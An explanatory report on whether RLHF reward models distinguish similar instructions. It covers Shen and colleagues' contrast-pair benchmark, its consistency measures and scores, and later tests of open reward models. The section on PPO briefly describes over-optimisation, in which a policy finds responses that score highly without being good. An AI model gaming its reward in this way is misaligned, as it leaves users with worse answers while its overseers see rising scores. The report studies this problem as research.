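# Reward models that confuse similar instructions, and what this means for RLHF

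## What does a reward model do, and what would make it consistent?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their responses. It suits goals such as helpfulness or good style, which people can recognise when they compare two texts but nobody can write down as a rule. A training run produces far more responses than people could read, so developers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would judge them. The reward model takes an instruction and a response and returns one number. Developers then train the language model to raise that number, so an error in the reward model can pass into the language model's behaviour.

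One such error is missing a small change in the instruction. A response that answers one question well may be useless for another that differs by a single word, so its score should fall. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested reward models on pairs of similar instructions and found them close to chance at matching each response to its own instruction.

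### RLHF in three steps

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) introduced the standard RLHF recipe along with InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT. The first step is supervised fine-tuning. A language model trained only on web text continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals, an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). To get a model that answers, the InstructGPT team collected about 13,000 instructions (also called prompts), paid labelers to write good responses, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them.

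The second step produces the reward model. For each of about 33,000 instructions, labelers ranked four to nine responses from the model. Each ranking was split into preference pairs, which are two responses to the same instruction with the better one labeled. Four responses give six pairs, and nine give thirty-six. The team then took the fine-tuned language model, removed the layer that predicts the next word, and trained the rest to output a single score.

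The training loss rests on a model of choice that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write $r_\theta(x,y)$ for the score that a reward model with adjustable parameters $\theta$ gives to response $y$ under instruction $x$, and call the preferred response $y_w$ and the other $y_l$. The model puts the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ at

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\theta(x,y_w)}}{e^{r_\theta(x,y_w)} + e^{r_\theta(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big),$$

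where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training looks for the parameters that make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

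Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of preference pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The loss on a pair is about 0.13 if the preferred response scores two points higher than the other, and about 2.13 if it scores two points lower.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. The zero point of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues had to set it separately by shifting all scores so that the labelers' own responses averaged zero. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that the shift can also differ between instructions. Adding an amount $c(x)$, called a prompt offset, to every score under instruction $x$ does not change any comparison between two responses to that instruction.

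In the third step the language model, now called the policy, trains against the reward model. It receives an instruction, writes a response and gets a score, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The InstructGPT team used about 31,000 instructions and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). In its usual form the objective is

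$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the policy, and $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ for the probabilities it gives to all possible responses to $x$. The first term is the expected reward: the average score of the responses that the policy writes. The second is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from the first step. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

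$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

which is zero when the two models give every response the same probability and grows as they drift apart. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. A large $\beta$ holds the policy near its starting point, and a small one lets it go further in search of reward. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgement. Without some restraint the policy can find responses that score highly and are not good, so that the learned reward keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. The name for this is over-optimisation. (InstructGPT's full objective also had a third term, which kept the policy practised at predicting ordinary text.)

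Training recipes have become longer since 2022. In the November 2026 edition of the textbook, Lambert describes RLHF as one component alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. Developers still use RLHF and related methods for what such checks can't judge. They also use reward models outside RLHF, to pick the best of several responses or to filter training data.

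### How developers judge a reward model

Developers usually measure a reward model by its within-prompt accuracy. They hold back some preference pairs from training and count how often the model scores the preferred response higher ($r_\theta(x,y_w) > r_\theta(x,y_l)$). Random guessing gives 50%. Perfect accuracy isn't achievable on most human data because labelers disagree.

Public benchmarks work in the same way. Each item in *RewardBench* (2024), the first of them, contains an instruction, a chosen response and a rejected one, drawn from chat, reasoning and safety. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), sets one correct response against three incorrect ones for most of its questions, which lowers the accuracy expected from random guessing to 25%. Both keep the instruction fixed, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski observed in October 2026 that common benchmarks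 still compare responses only within the same prompt.

This suits the training loss, which makes the same comparison. But both responses in an ordinary preference pair are attempts at the same instruction, and both are usually on topic. One may just be clearer, fuller or more polite. A reward model could rank many such pairs correctly from the responses alone, so we couldn't tell from its accuracy how much it had used the instruction.

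### Contrast pairs and the two measures of consistency

A contrast pair consists of two similar instructions that need different answers, each with its own good response. Shen and colleagues introduce the idea with the question "What does RAM stand for in computing?" and the same question about ROM. Both responses correctly expand a computing abbreviation and are about equally long and well written, so a reward model can't reliably identify the right one without using the instruction.

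Calling the instructions $x_A$ and $x_B$ and their responses $y_A$ and $y_B$, there are four combinations to score:

| | $y_A$: "Random Access Memory." | $y_B$: "Read-Only Memory." |
|---|---|---|
| $x_A$: What does RAM stand for in computing? | $r_\theta(x_A,y_A)$, matched | $r_\theta(x_A,y_B)$, mismatched |
| $x_B$: What does ROM stand for in computing? | $r_\theta(x_B,y_A)$, mismatched | $r_\theta(x_B,y_B)$, matched |

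Response consistency is a comparison along the top row. The instruction stays the same, and the reward model should score that instruction's own response above the other one. Over $N$ contrast pairs, the measure is the share in which it does:

$$C_{\mathrm{res}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,r_\theta(x_A^i,y_A^i) > r_\theta(x_A^i,y_B^i)\,\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ counts 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Instruction consistency is the comparison down the left-hand column. Now the response stays the same, and it should score higher under its own instruction than under the other:

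$$C_{\mathrm{ins}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,r_\theta(x_A^i,y_A^i) > r_\theta(x_B^i,y_A^i)\,\big].$$

Response consistency compares two responses to one instruction, as the Bradley–Terry loss does in training, except that the losing response is a good answer to a different instruction. Instruction consistency compares scores across instructions, which the loss never does. Shen and colleagues therefore expected standard reward models to do worse on it.

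Suppose the top row of the table holds scores of 2.0 and 1.5, and the bottom row 2.4 and 1.9. The row comparison is correct because 2.0 is greater than 1.5, but the column comparison is wrong because 2.0 is less than 2.4. Subtracting one point from both scores in the bottom row makes the column comparison correct too. This is a prompt offset, so it doesn't change the training loss or how responses to the same instruction are ranked. The reward model now passes both comparisons by accident, since it still scores "Random Access Memory" half a point above "Read-Only Memory" under both questions, including the one about ROM. Over many pairs, such accidents cancel as long as nothing systematic decides which instruction is A and which is B. A score that doesn't reflect whether the response matches the instruction then ends up near 50% on both measures, which is the chance level.

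The idea of testing with near-identical inputs is older than RLHF. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed it for language processing in general in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, building on earlier work with minimally different examples. They argued that test data usually come from the same source as training data and have the same gaps. In one well-known dataset, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in examples where it does. A model that picks up on those words scores well without understanding the sentences. To prevent this, experts edit a test item slightly so that the correct answer changes but the features a model might exploit remain. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. For example, a caption that correctly describes a picture of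 two chow dogs facing each other becomes false when "chow dogs" is changed to "cats".

Shen and colleagues adopted the principle with two changes. Gardner and colleagues wanted people to write the edits, because a program that could reliably change the correct answer would mostly need to be able to do the task already. Shen and colleagues avoid this difficulty by automatically searching existing datasets for similar instructions, each with its own response. They also made the test more lenient. A model passes a contrast set only if it gets every item right, whereas the two consistency measures count each comparison separately. Under the stricter rule, the reward model with the invented scores could never pass the test in the table, because it always scores the same answer higher and so gets one of the two rows wrong.

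Gardner and colleagues state a limit of contrast sets that also applies here. A model that fails on them has a fault, but one that passes may still be unsound, because nobody can test every small change.

### An older meaning of "consistency"

In language processing, "consistency" usually means something close to the opposite. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) defines it as behaviour that stays the same when the input's wording changes but its meaning does not. A model should name the same television network whether it completes "Homeland premiered on" or "Homeland originally aired on". The answer need not be correct, so a model that gives the same answer to every question of a certain kind is perfectly consistent in this sense.

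Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) apply a version of this requirement to reward models in *reWordBench*. They ask that a reward model give nearly the same score when someone rephrases the instruction and response, for example when "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" becomes "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea". Because even a harmless edit can make a text slightly worse, they mainly check whether the model still ranks two responses in the same order. They call this property *robustness*, describe Shen and colleagues' work as a study of *sensitivity*, and regard the two as complementary.

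A reward model needs to respond to changes in an instruction's meaning and to ignore changes that affect only its wording. It can do either without the other. If it ignored the instruction altogether, rewording would not affect its scores, but it would do no better than chance on contrast pairs. If it reacted to every change of wording, it might separate RAM from ROM and still give two paraphrases of the same question very different scores. From here on, this report uses "consistency" as Shen and colleagues do, to mean that the score must change when the meaning of the instruction changes.

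Measurement can show whether a reward model that ranks ordinary preference pairs well fails on contrast pairs. It is harder to tell whether such failures matter for training. A policy that seldom answers "Read-Only Memory" to a question about RAM will seldom be scored on that mistake, and a prompt offset cannot change which of its responses to a given instruction scores highest. But training also moves the policy towards responses that score well, and a reward that depends only weakly on the instruction does little to push it towards answering the question asked.

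## What did the first test with paired instructions find?

The question about RAM and ROM illustrates a contrast pair, but a measurement requires many pairs. Shen and colleagues collected pairs from four existing datasets, called the resulting benchmark Contrast Instructions, and used it to test reward models trained on the same four datasets. They first published the work, with data and code, in September 2023. A version with fuller appendices appeared in 2024 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

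The main reward models tested picked the right response for an instruction in 53.6% of pairs and the right instruction for a response in 49.4%. Guessing would give 50% on both. On ordinary preference pairs from the same datasets, these models were right 75.6% of the time. All of them were small, and the newest dated from 2023.

### How the team found similar instructions

Each of the four datasets contains instructions with several responses that people have compared or rated. StackExchange has questions and users' answers from a family of question-and-answer websites. WMT, from a yearly machine translation competition, has sentences to translate. RealSumm has news articles to summarise, and the Twitter dataset has tweets to paraphrase. Each instruction in these last three datasets is a task prompt, such as a request for a summary, followed by the text to work on. The task is the same throughout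 each dataset, so two instructions from it differ mainly in that text.

To find similar instructions, the team used SimCSE, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with related meanings tend to get embeddings that point in similar directions. For two embeddings $u$ and $v$, the usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

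which equals 1 when the directions coincide. Shen and colleagues kept pairs of instructions with a cosine between 0.75 and 0.9. (An appendix mentions 0.8 to 0.9 as an example of such a range.) The lower limit keeps the two instructions close enough to be confusing, and the upper limit is there to exclude instructions that ask for the same thing in different words. Each instruction brought along a response that people had preferred for it. All pairs came from the test portion of the datasets, which the team had held back from training.

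One StackExchange pair is as clean as the example with RAM and ROM. Its two questions differ by one word, and the correct answer to each is wrong for the other. The first asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and the second asks for those in additive colour models (red, green and blue).

The printed examples from the other datasets look different. In the WMT pair, two German news sentences report the same disaster. One says a tsunami set off by a strong earthquake killed at least 410 people in Indonesia, and the other says the earthquake in the province of Central Sulawesi killed 410. The response to each is its English translation. Swapping the translations would give the reader roughly the right news but a bad translation.

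The Twitter pair is even closer. Both tweets say that the American football player EJ Manuel is the first quarterback chosen in the draft, but one uses slang and the other gives the year and the league. The paraphrases are "My boy EJ Manuel being the 1st QB picked" and "EJ Manuel selected as the 1st QB in the 2013 NFL Draft". Each fits its tweet better in tone and detail, but a reader might accept either paraphrase for either tweet.

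The RealSumm pair, by contrast, has two unrelated stories. One article is about a woman who lost her home when storms hit Staten Island in 2012, and the other is about an English couple who had almost given up on having a child after cancer treatment left the husband infertile. In both, people lose hope. The summaries name the people involved, so the names alone would be enough to match each summary to its article.

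These differences follow from the method. The search measures general similarity and doesn't check whether the two instructions need different answers, or how different those answers should be. It also discards every pair with a cosine similarity above 0.9, including any in which changing a single word reverses the answer, so some of the hardest pairs may be missing. Of the four datasets, only StackExchange contains questions like the one about RAM. The other three test whether a reward model can match a translation, paraphrase or summary to its source text. That also requires reading the instruction, but missing one word in a question is a smaller error than accepting a summary of a different article.

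### The scores

The team built its main reward models from LLaMA-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters that Meta released earlier in 2023. They trained with the Bradley–Terry loss and, to save computing power, used low-rank adapters, which leave the model's original parameters unchanged and train a much smaller number of added ones. They trained a separate reward model for each dataset and stopped when accuracy on held-out development data peaked. The exception is StackExchange, where the scores come from the published reward model of StackLLaMA, an open project that had already applied RLHF to questions from those sites.

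The scores for the four datasets, in percent, were:

| | StackExchange | WMT | Twitter | RealSumm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference pairs | 67.3 | 78.0 | 85.0 | 72.1 | 75.6 |
| Response consistency | 50.1 | 56.4 | 60.1 | 47.7 | 53.6 |
| Instruction consistency | 48.2 | 48.4 | 48.5 | 52.6 | 49.4 |

Response consistency varied by dataset, which the average doesn't show. The reward models did better than chance on Twitter and WMT, though far worse than on ordinary pairs, and were at chance on StackExchange and RealSumm. RealSumm had the lowest score of the four, even though a good summary, like a good translation or paraphrase, has to be faithful to its source. This counts against one possible explanation for the better results on tweets and translations, which is that the need for faithfulness may have already made people's preferences in the training data depend on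 the instruction.

The paper does not report how many contrast pairs each dataset supplied, so the smaller differences are hard to judge. If a model guesses on $N$ independent pairs, its score lands within $98/\sqrt{N}$ percentage points of 50% about 95% of the time, which is roughly 10 points for 100 pairs and 3 points for 1,000. Twitter's 60.1% is distinguishable from guessing if the dataset had about 95 pairs or more, and WMT's 56.4% if it had about 235 or more. RealSumm's 47.7% would be distinguishable only with more than 1,800 pairs, so it is little evidence that this model preferred the wrong summaries. Scores drop by 17 to 25 points from ordinary pairs to contrast pairs on every dataset, which is too much for sampling error to explain unless the datasets were tiny.

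Instruction consistency was within three points of 50% on every dataset, even Twitter, where response consistency was highest. As Shen and colleagues had expected, instruction consistency was lower than response consistency, by an average of four points, although it was higher on RealSumm.

They also trained one reward model on all four datasets together, in case a wider range of tasks would teach it to pay more attention to the instruction. This multi-task model averaged 53.0% on response consistency and 48.8% on instruction consistency, slightly below the separate models. Response consistency rose to 50.7% on RealSumm but fell to 53.4% on WMT and 58.1% on Twitter. The team guesses that the four tasks have too little in common for training on one to help with another.

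### Did larger models do better?

An appendix repeats the test with three smaller and older base models. The averages over the four datasets, in percent, were:

| Base model | Parameters | Ordinary preference pairs | Response consistency | Instruction consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 72.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 73.5 | 52.3 | 50.2 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 74.1 | 51.8 | 50.2 |
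| LLaMA | 7 billion | 75.6 | 53.6 | 49.4 |

From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy on ordinary pairs rose by about three points. Response consistency rose by less than two points, and instruction consistency fell by a similar amount. Within this range of sizes, larger models were somewhat better at judging ordinary responses but hardly any better at matching responses to instructions.

This is weak evidence about size in general. The largest model has less than five times as many parameters as the smallest, and the two differ in more than size, since GPT-2 dates from 2019 and LLaMA from 2023. LLaMA, the newest base model, was clearly better than the three older ones at two of the tasks. Its response consistency was 60.1% on Twitter, where the older models scored between 52.4% and 53.5%, and 56.4% on WMT, where they scored between 50.6% and 51.6%. Its average shows less of this improvement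 because it scored about five points below them on RealSumm. We can't tell from a trend based on four averages whether much larger models would have kept improving.

The appendix is more useful for StackExchange, where the main result came from the StackLLaMA reward model, which another project had trained. The team trained the three older models itself, and they scored 50.2%, 52.0% and 50.8% on the same pairs, so the result is not limited to StackLLaMA.

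### Why the ordinary test did not reveal the problem

Shen and colleagues attribute the gap between the two tests to how easy ordinary preference pairs are. In the Twitter and RealSumm data, each response has a human rating from 0 to 1, which the team compared with the reward model's score. The scores followed the ratings only loosely, with rank correlations below 0.5, and were least reliable for responses of similar quality. A reward model can usually distinguish a clearly good response from a clearly bad one, so its accuracy will look high on a test set with many such pairs even though it is poor at finer distinctions.

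A contrast pair offers no such help, because people preferred each response under its own instruction. The other explanation, given earlier, is that a reward model can often rank an ordinary pair without using the instruction. The study does not separate the two explanations, but a test could do so by pairing responses of equal quality to a single instruction. If the reward model failed there too, its trouble would be with close calls in general.

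Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of consistency. When the team added training examples in the same format as the contrast pairs, LLaMA's response consistency rose from 53.6% to 64.2% and its instruction consistency from 49.4% to 62.9%, but its accuracy on ordinary pairs rose only from 75.6% to 76.6%.

### Can anyone solve these pairs?

A program chose the pairs, so some might have no clear answer. If so, scores near 50% would mean little. To check this, three of the paper's authors first judged 100 randomly chosen items without a search engine or any other tool. Taking the majority answer for each item, they averaged 82.8% on response consistency and 81.7% on instruction consistency.

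In the first round, the annotators got about one item in six wrong. In a second round, they could look things up and use a translation program, and their averages rose to 96.3% and 96.1%, so most of the earlier mistakes had come from missing knowledge. The team also gave the pairs to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which reached 95.5% and 96.0%.

The next table gives each result as response consistency followed by instruction consistency, in percent:

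| | StackExchange | WMT | Twitter | RealSumm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B reward models | 50.1 / 48.2 | 56.4 / 48.4 | 60.1 / 48.5 | 47.7 / 52.6 |
| People without tools | 81.0 / 82.1 | 89.0 / 84.3 | 83.0 / 81.2 | 78.0 / 79.2 |
| People with tools | 93.2 / 92.3 | 99.4 / 99.6 | 96.0 / 97.0 | 96.5 / 95.4 |
| GPT-4 | 91.2 / 91.8 | 98.4 / 98.8 | 96.8 / 97.2 | 95.4 / 96.2 |

The human figures have weaknesses. The annotators had designed the benchmark and knew what it was for. With 100 items, a score of about 83% has a margin of error of around plus or minus 7 points. A score of 84.3% isn't possible on 100 items, so at least some of the figures must come from a different number of items or from averaging that the paper doesn't describe. The RealSumm result is the oddest. Matching a summary to its article needs no outside knowledge, and in the printed example the names are enough to find the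 answer, but the annotators missed more than a fifth of these items until they had search tools. Many of the RealSumm pairs must be harder than the example, or the annotators were less careful in the first round.

None of this comes close to closing the gap, since the reward models were about 30 points behind the unaided annotators and more than 40 behind GPT-4, which had no stake in the benchmark. The pair about EJ Manuel suggested that either paraphrase might do for either tweet. Even if that is so, the high scores on Twitter show that people and GPT-4 nearly always agreed with the benchmark about which one fits better.

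### What the comparison with GPT-4 leaves open

GPT-4's success shows that a language model can work out the right answers from the text. The failure is therefore specific to these reward models, not inherent to language models. Shen and colleagues suggest that the standard way of training reward models causes it. Their comparison can't establish this, because GPT-4 differed from the reward models in more than its training.

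GPT-4 had an easier task than the reward model. The team gave it two combinations of instruction and response side by side and asked which one people would prefer, judging by relevance, coherence and helpfulness. GPT-4 could compare the two directly, and the prompt told it to consider how well the response suited the instruction. A reward model scores each combination separately, without access to the alternative, and has to give the matched one a higher score. GPT-4 was also a far more capable model than LLaMA-7B.

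The study didn't test LLaMA-7B on the same pairs before training it as a reward model, which would have been a fairer comparison. Such a test could have checked whether the model assigned "Random Access Memory" a higher probability after the question about RAM than after the one about ROM. If the model could match responses to instructions before the training but not afterwards, the training would be the cause.

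The extra training on contrast pairs improved both measures by more than ten points, so the choice of training data clearly matters. But the model still scored more than 30 points below GPT-4, even after training in the same format as the test. Ordinary preference data therefore can't be the only obstacle. Either the team supplied too few contrast pairs, or a model of this size, trained through low-rank adapters, could not learn much more from them.

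### What a score of 50% means

It is tempting to conclude that a reward model at chance ignores the instruction, but a model can use it and still score 50%. Both responses in a contrast pair are good answers to something, and one may be better written than the other. Suppose a reward model gives half a point to any response that fits its instruction, and a full point to the better-written response in each pair, whatever the instruction. If $y_B$ is the better-written one, the scores are:

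| | $y_A$ | $y_B$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_A$ | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| $x_B$ | 0.0 | 1.5 |

Under $x_A$, the model scores the wrong response, $y_B$, higher because its better writing outweighs $y_A$'s closer match to the instruction. If $y_A$ were the better-written response, the model would score it higher. Over many pairs, each case comes up about half the time, so response consistency is 50%, even though every score depends on the instruction.

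Instruction consistency doesn't have this weakness, since it compares two scores for the same response. In the table, the comparison is correct because 0.5 is greater than 0.0. But a prompt offset can reverse the comparison, as in the earlier example, and large random offsets can also bring this measure down to 50%.

Adding up the scores along each diagonal of the table removes both problems, because a better-written response or a prompt offset adds the same amount to both sums. The two matched combinations sum to 2.0 and the two mismatched ones to 1.0. For the reward model with the invented scores for RAM and ROM, which made no use of the match, both sums are 3.9. Shen and colleagues report only the separate comparisons, so their results can't distinguish a model that ignores the instruction from one that gives it too little weight. In either case, the match affects the score less than other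 differences between the texts do, which is already a problem for a developer who wants the policy to answer the question asked.

The benchmark also tests reward models on good answers to a different instruction, which are rare in their training data. Machine learning models often perform poorly on unfamiliar material, and here that does harm only if the policy starts to write such answers. Shen and colleagues knew that their benchmark doesn't measure everything a reward model needs, and they also trained policies to see whether consistency makes a practical difference.

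### Later use of the benchmark

Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *It Takes Two*, adapted the method to choose instructions for reinforcement learning. They used reward models based on LLaMA 2, the successor to the model in the original study. For each instruction, they retrieved 30 similar ones and scored the responses to those as if they answered the original instruction. Whenever a borrowed response scored higher than the correct one, they recorded the difference and gave it more weight if the policy was likely to write that response. The weighting allows for the possibility that some of a reward model's mistakes never come up in training. The method also assumes that the borrowed response is always worse, which Lu and colleagues regard as guaranteed. The pair of tweets about EJ Manuel suggests that the difference can be small.

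Nobody appears to have tested newer reward models on the original four datasets. Tests of current models use other material. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) write prompts that each suit one of four responses, while Modrzejewski and Radzikowski score responses under substituted prompts. Their results therefore can't be compared directly with the 2023 results of 53.6% and 49.4%.

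## Do current reward models still confuse similar instructions?

That depends on how similar the instructions are. Open reward models from 2024 and 2025 nearly always score a response higher under its own instruction than under an unrelated one, and usually higher than under a related one. They do much worse when a response does almost what the instruction asks but misses one requirement. In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that even the best dedicated reward models ranked such responses only slightly better than chance, far behind the strongest general language models.

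The tests cover only open reward models, because the companies behind the leading chatbots seldom release theirs.

### Unrelated instructions

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran the most direct test. They took responses from HelpSteer2, a collection of conversations with human ratings, and scored each one under its own prompt and under four others drawn at random. In this mismatch test, the response stays the same, so any change in its score comes from the prompt. The six main reward models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, and three learned from preference pairs and three from ratings.

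A model is correct on a response if it scores the response higher when paired with its original prompt than with any of the four wrong prompts. Guessing would be correct 20% of the time. Five of the models were correct on 94% to 99% of responses, and the sixth, from the open Tulu 3 project, was correct on 88%.

The test also measures how far the score falls. Over $N$ responses, the average fall is

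$$M=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{r(x_i,y_i)-\bar r(x'_i,y_i)}{s},$$

where $\bar r(x'_i,y_i)$ is the average score of response $y_i$ under the wrong prompts and $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores that responses get under their own prompts. The fall was 1.1 standard deviations for Tulu 3 and between 3.2 and 3.7 for the other five. A fall of three standard deviations takes an average response below almost everything the model normally scores.

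Model size made little difference. A Skywork reward model with 0.6 billion parameters passed the test on 99% of responses. On HelpSteer, an older dataset of the same kind, three models with 27 to 72 billion parameters passed it on 97% to 99%.

A small formatting mistake can hide this ability. Five of the six models expect a marker at the end of the response. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski left it out, the fall shrank from 3.2 standard deviations to 0.5 for the newer Skywork model, and from 3.3 to 0.3 for another model, URM. Someone who makes this mistake could wrongly conclude that a reward model hardly uses the prompt.

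### Is it the response or the prompt?

A response could also score higher under its own prompt because the model gives higher scores to everything under that prompt. To see how this could distort the test, write the score as a sum of three parts:

$$r(x,y)=c(x)+g(y)+m(x,y).$$

The first is the prompt offset. The second, $g(y)$, is the prompt-free part of the reward, which depends on the response alone. The third, $m(x,y)$, is the matching part, which depends on how well the response fits this particular prompt. Comparing the same response under two prompts removes $g(y)$ and leaves

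$$r(x,y)-r(x',y)=\big[c(x)-c(x')\big]+\big[m(x,y)-m(x',y)\big].$$

The test is meant to measure the second bracket. With random prompts, the first bracket averages out because the right and wrong prompts come from the same collection. It may not average out when someone writes the wrong prompts specially for the test. For example, a language model's version of a user's question may be shorter or tidier than the original, and that difference may change the reward model's score for any response.

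Modrzejewski and Radzikowski checked for this by replacing every response with the stock reply "Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help." This reply suits all prompts about equally badly, so differences in its score mostly reflect the offset. When the original prompt was compared with random prompts, it gave the reply the highest score 19% to 21% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance.

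They repeated the check with three related prompts per original, written by the language model Qwen3-8B. Most models were again at chance (25%), except for DPA (43%) and the older Skywork model (47%). With the real responses, the original prompt won 94% to 97% of the time, so offsets explain some, but not most, of the result for these two models.

### Closer instructions

The next table gives the ranges for the six main models, with drops measured in standard deviations. Accuracy is the share of responses that score higher under their own prompt than under every wrong one.

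| Wrong prompts | Accuracy | Chance | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four random prompts | 88–99% | 20% | 1.1–3.7 |
| Four nearest by shared words | 90–98% | 20% | 1.2–3.4 |
| Four nearest by embedding | 88–98% | 20% | 1.2–3.3 |
| Three related tasks | 94–97% | 25% | 1.1–2.6 |
| Different domain | 97–99% | 50%, if one variant each | 1.2–3.4 |
| Broader question | 90–95% | 50%, if one variant each | 0.7–1.2 |
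| Sub-question | 69–79% | 50%, if one variant each | 0.7–1.3 |

The "nearest" prompts were hardly more difficult than random ones, but they may not have been very near. They came from a collection of 519 prompts, with no minimum similarity required, so the closest match to a question about tax law might be about another subject. Shen and colleagues accepted only pairs above a similarity threshold.

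Related tasks are a harder test than random prompts because Qwen3-8B wrote them specifically for each prompt. For five of the models, the score fell 29% to 48% less than it did under random prompts, but it still fell for nearly every response.

The last three rows are harder to interpret. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski name the variants but don't define them. They also don't give a chance level, which is 50% only if each original prompt had one variant of each kind. They report no stock-reply check for these variants, so offsets could be influencing the results.

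Reward models were least accurate on sub-questions, but some of their mistakes there may not be real errors. If someone asks for the causes and treatment of a disease, a good response also answers the narrower question about its causes. Although it includes more than that question needs, a reward model could reasonably score it about as high. Broader questions are a clearer test because the original response leaves part of them unanswered, and the models were right on these at least 90% of the time. Average scores fell by similar amounts for both kinds of variant, so scores under sub-questions must have varied more, with large falls for some responses and none for others. This would be expected if the original response suits some sub-questions and not others.

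None of the variants resembles the RAM and ROM pair, where the instructions are almost identical but the answer to each is wrong for the other.

### Does the prompt affect which response wins?

A mismatch test, like instruction consistency, compares one response across prompts. In RLHF, responses to the same prompt compete, so it also matters whether the reward model uses the prompt to choose between them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski provide some evidence on this. For responses to the same prompt, they measured how many standard deviations a model's score rises when the human rating is one standard deviation higher. Then they scored the same responses under random wrong prompts.

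If a model ranked responses mainly by qualities that don't depend on the prompt, such as clarity, a wrong prompt would make little difference. This was largely true of Tulu 3 on HelpSteer2, where the slope fell from 0.30 under the right prompt to 0.23 under wrong ones. In the other five models, the slope fell by about two thirds or more, for example from 0.46 to 0.06 in the older Skywork model. Tulu 3 depended more on the prompt on HelpSteer, where its slope fell from 0.34 to 0.13.

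Ordinary accuracy would not have shown the difference. On HelpSteer2, Tulu 3 agreed with the raters on 73% of pairs, in the middle of the six models' range of 70% to 77%.

### One changed word

Replacing "best" with "worst" in a question nearly reverses which answers are good. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used this contrast on ten open reward models, nine of them from the top twenty of the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025. Three of the ten are also among the six models in the mismatch test.

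They asked "What, in one word, is the best thing ever?" and the same question with "worst". They used every token (a word or piece of text that the model can process as a unit) in each model's vocabulary as a response. Models built on Llama 3 had about 128,000 tokens and those built on Gemma had 256,000.

The models did react to the change. Words with positive associations scored higher under "best", and words with negative associations scored higher under "worst". But many tokens scored low under both questions, and a few scored high under both, so one ranking was not simply the reverse of the other.

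Much of this overlap is reasonable. A fragment of computer code answers neither question, and "depends" is a passable reply to either. Other cases look like errors. "Sonder", a recently coined word for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as rich as one's own, scored high even as an answer to what the worst thing ever is. When the team searched for the short answers that a 2-billion-parameter model scored lowest, "Jews" appeared for both "greatest" and "worst". Christian and colleagues suspect that training against harmful content led the models to give low scores to words for certain groups of people, whatever the question.

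In the same small model, the best answers the search found scored 9.4 for "greatest" and only 4.6 for "worst". Christian and colleagues think the model may avoid negative sentiment even where the question calls for it. A prompt offset could produce the same gap, though, because the two scores belong to different questions. The reversal in word rankings is stronger evidence because each ranking compares responses to the same question. It also shows that changing a single word in the instruction can change a reward model's ranking, at least when that word reverses the tone of a good answer, which swapping RAM for ROM does not do.

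### Removing the instruction

In mathematics, reward models seem to depend much less on the question. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that deleting the problem statement barely changed the scores that leading reward models gave to solutions, while altering numbers or disrupting the order of the reasoning changed them significantly. "Consistency" here means that the steps of a solution fit together, regardless of which problem it solves.

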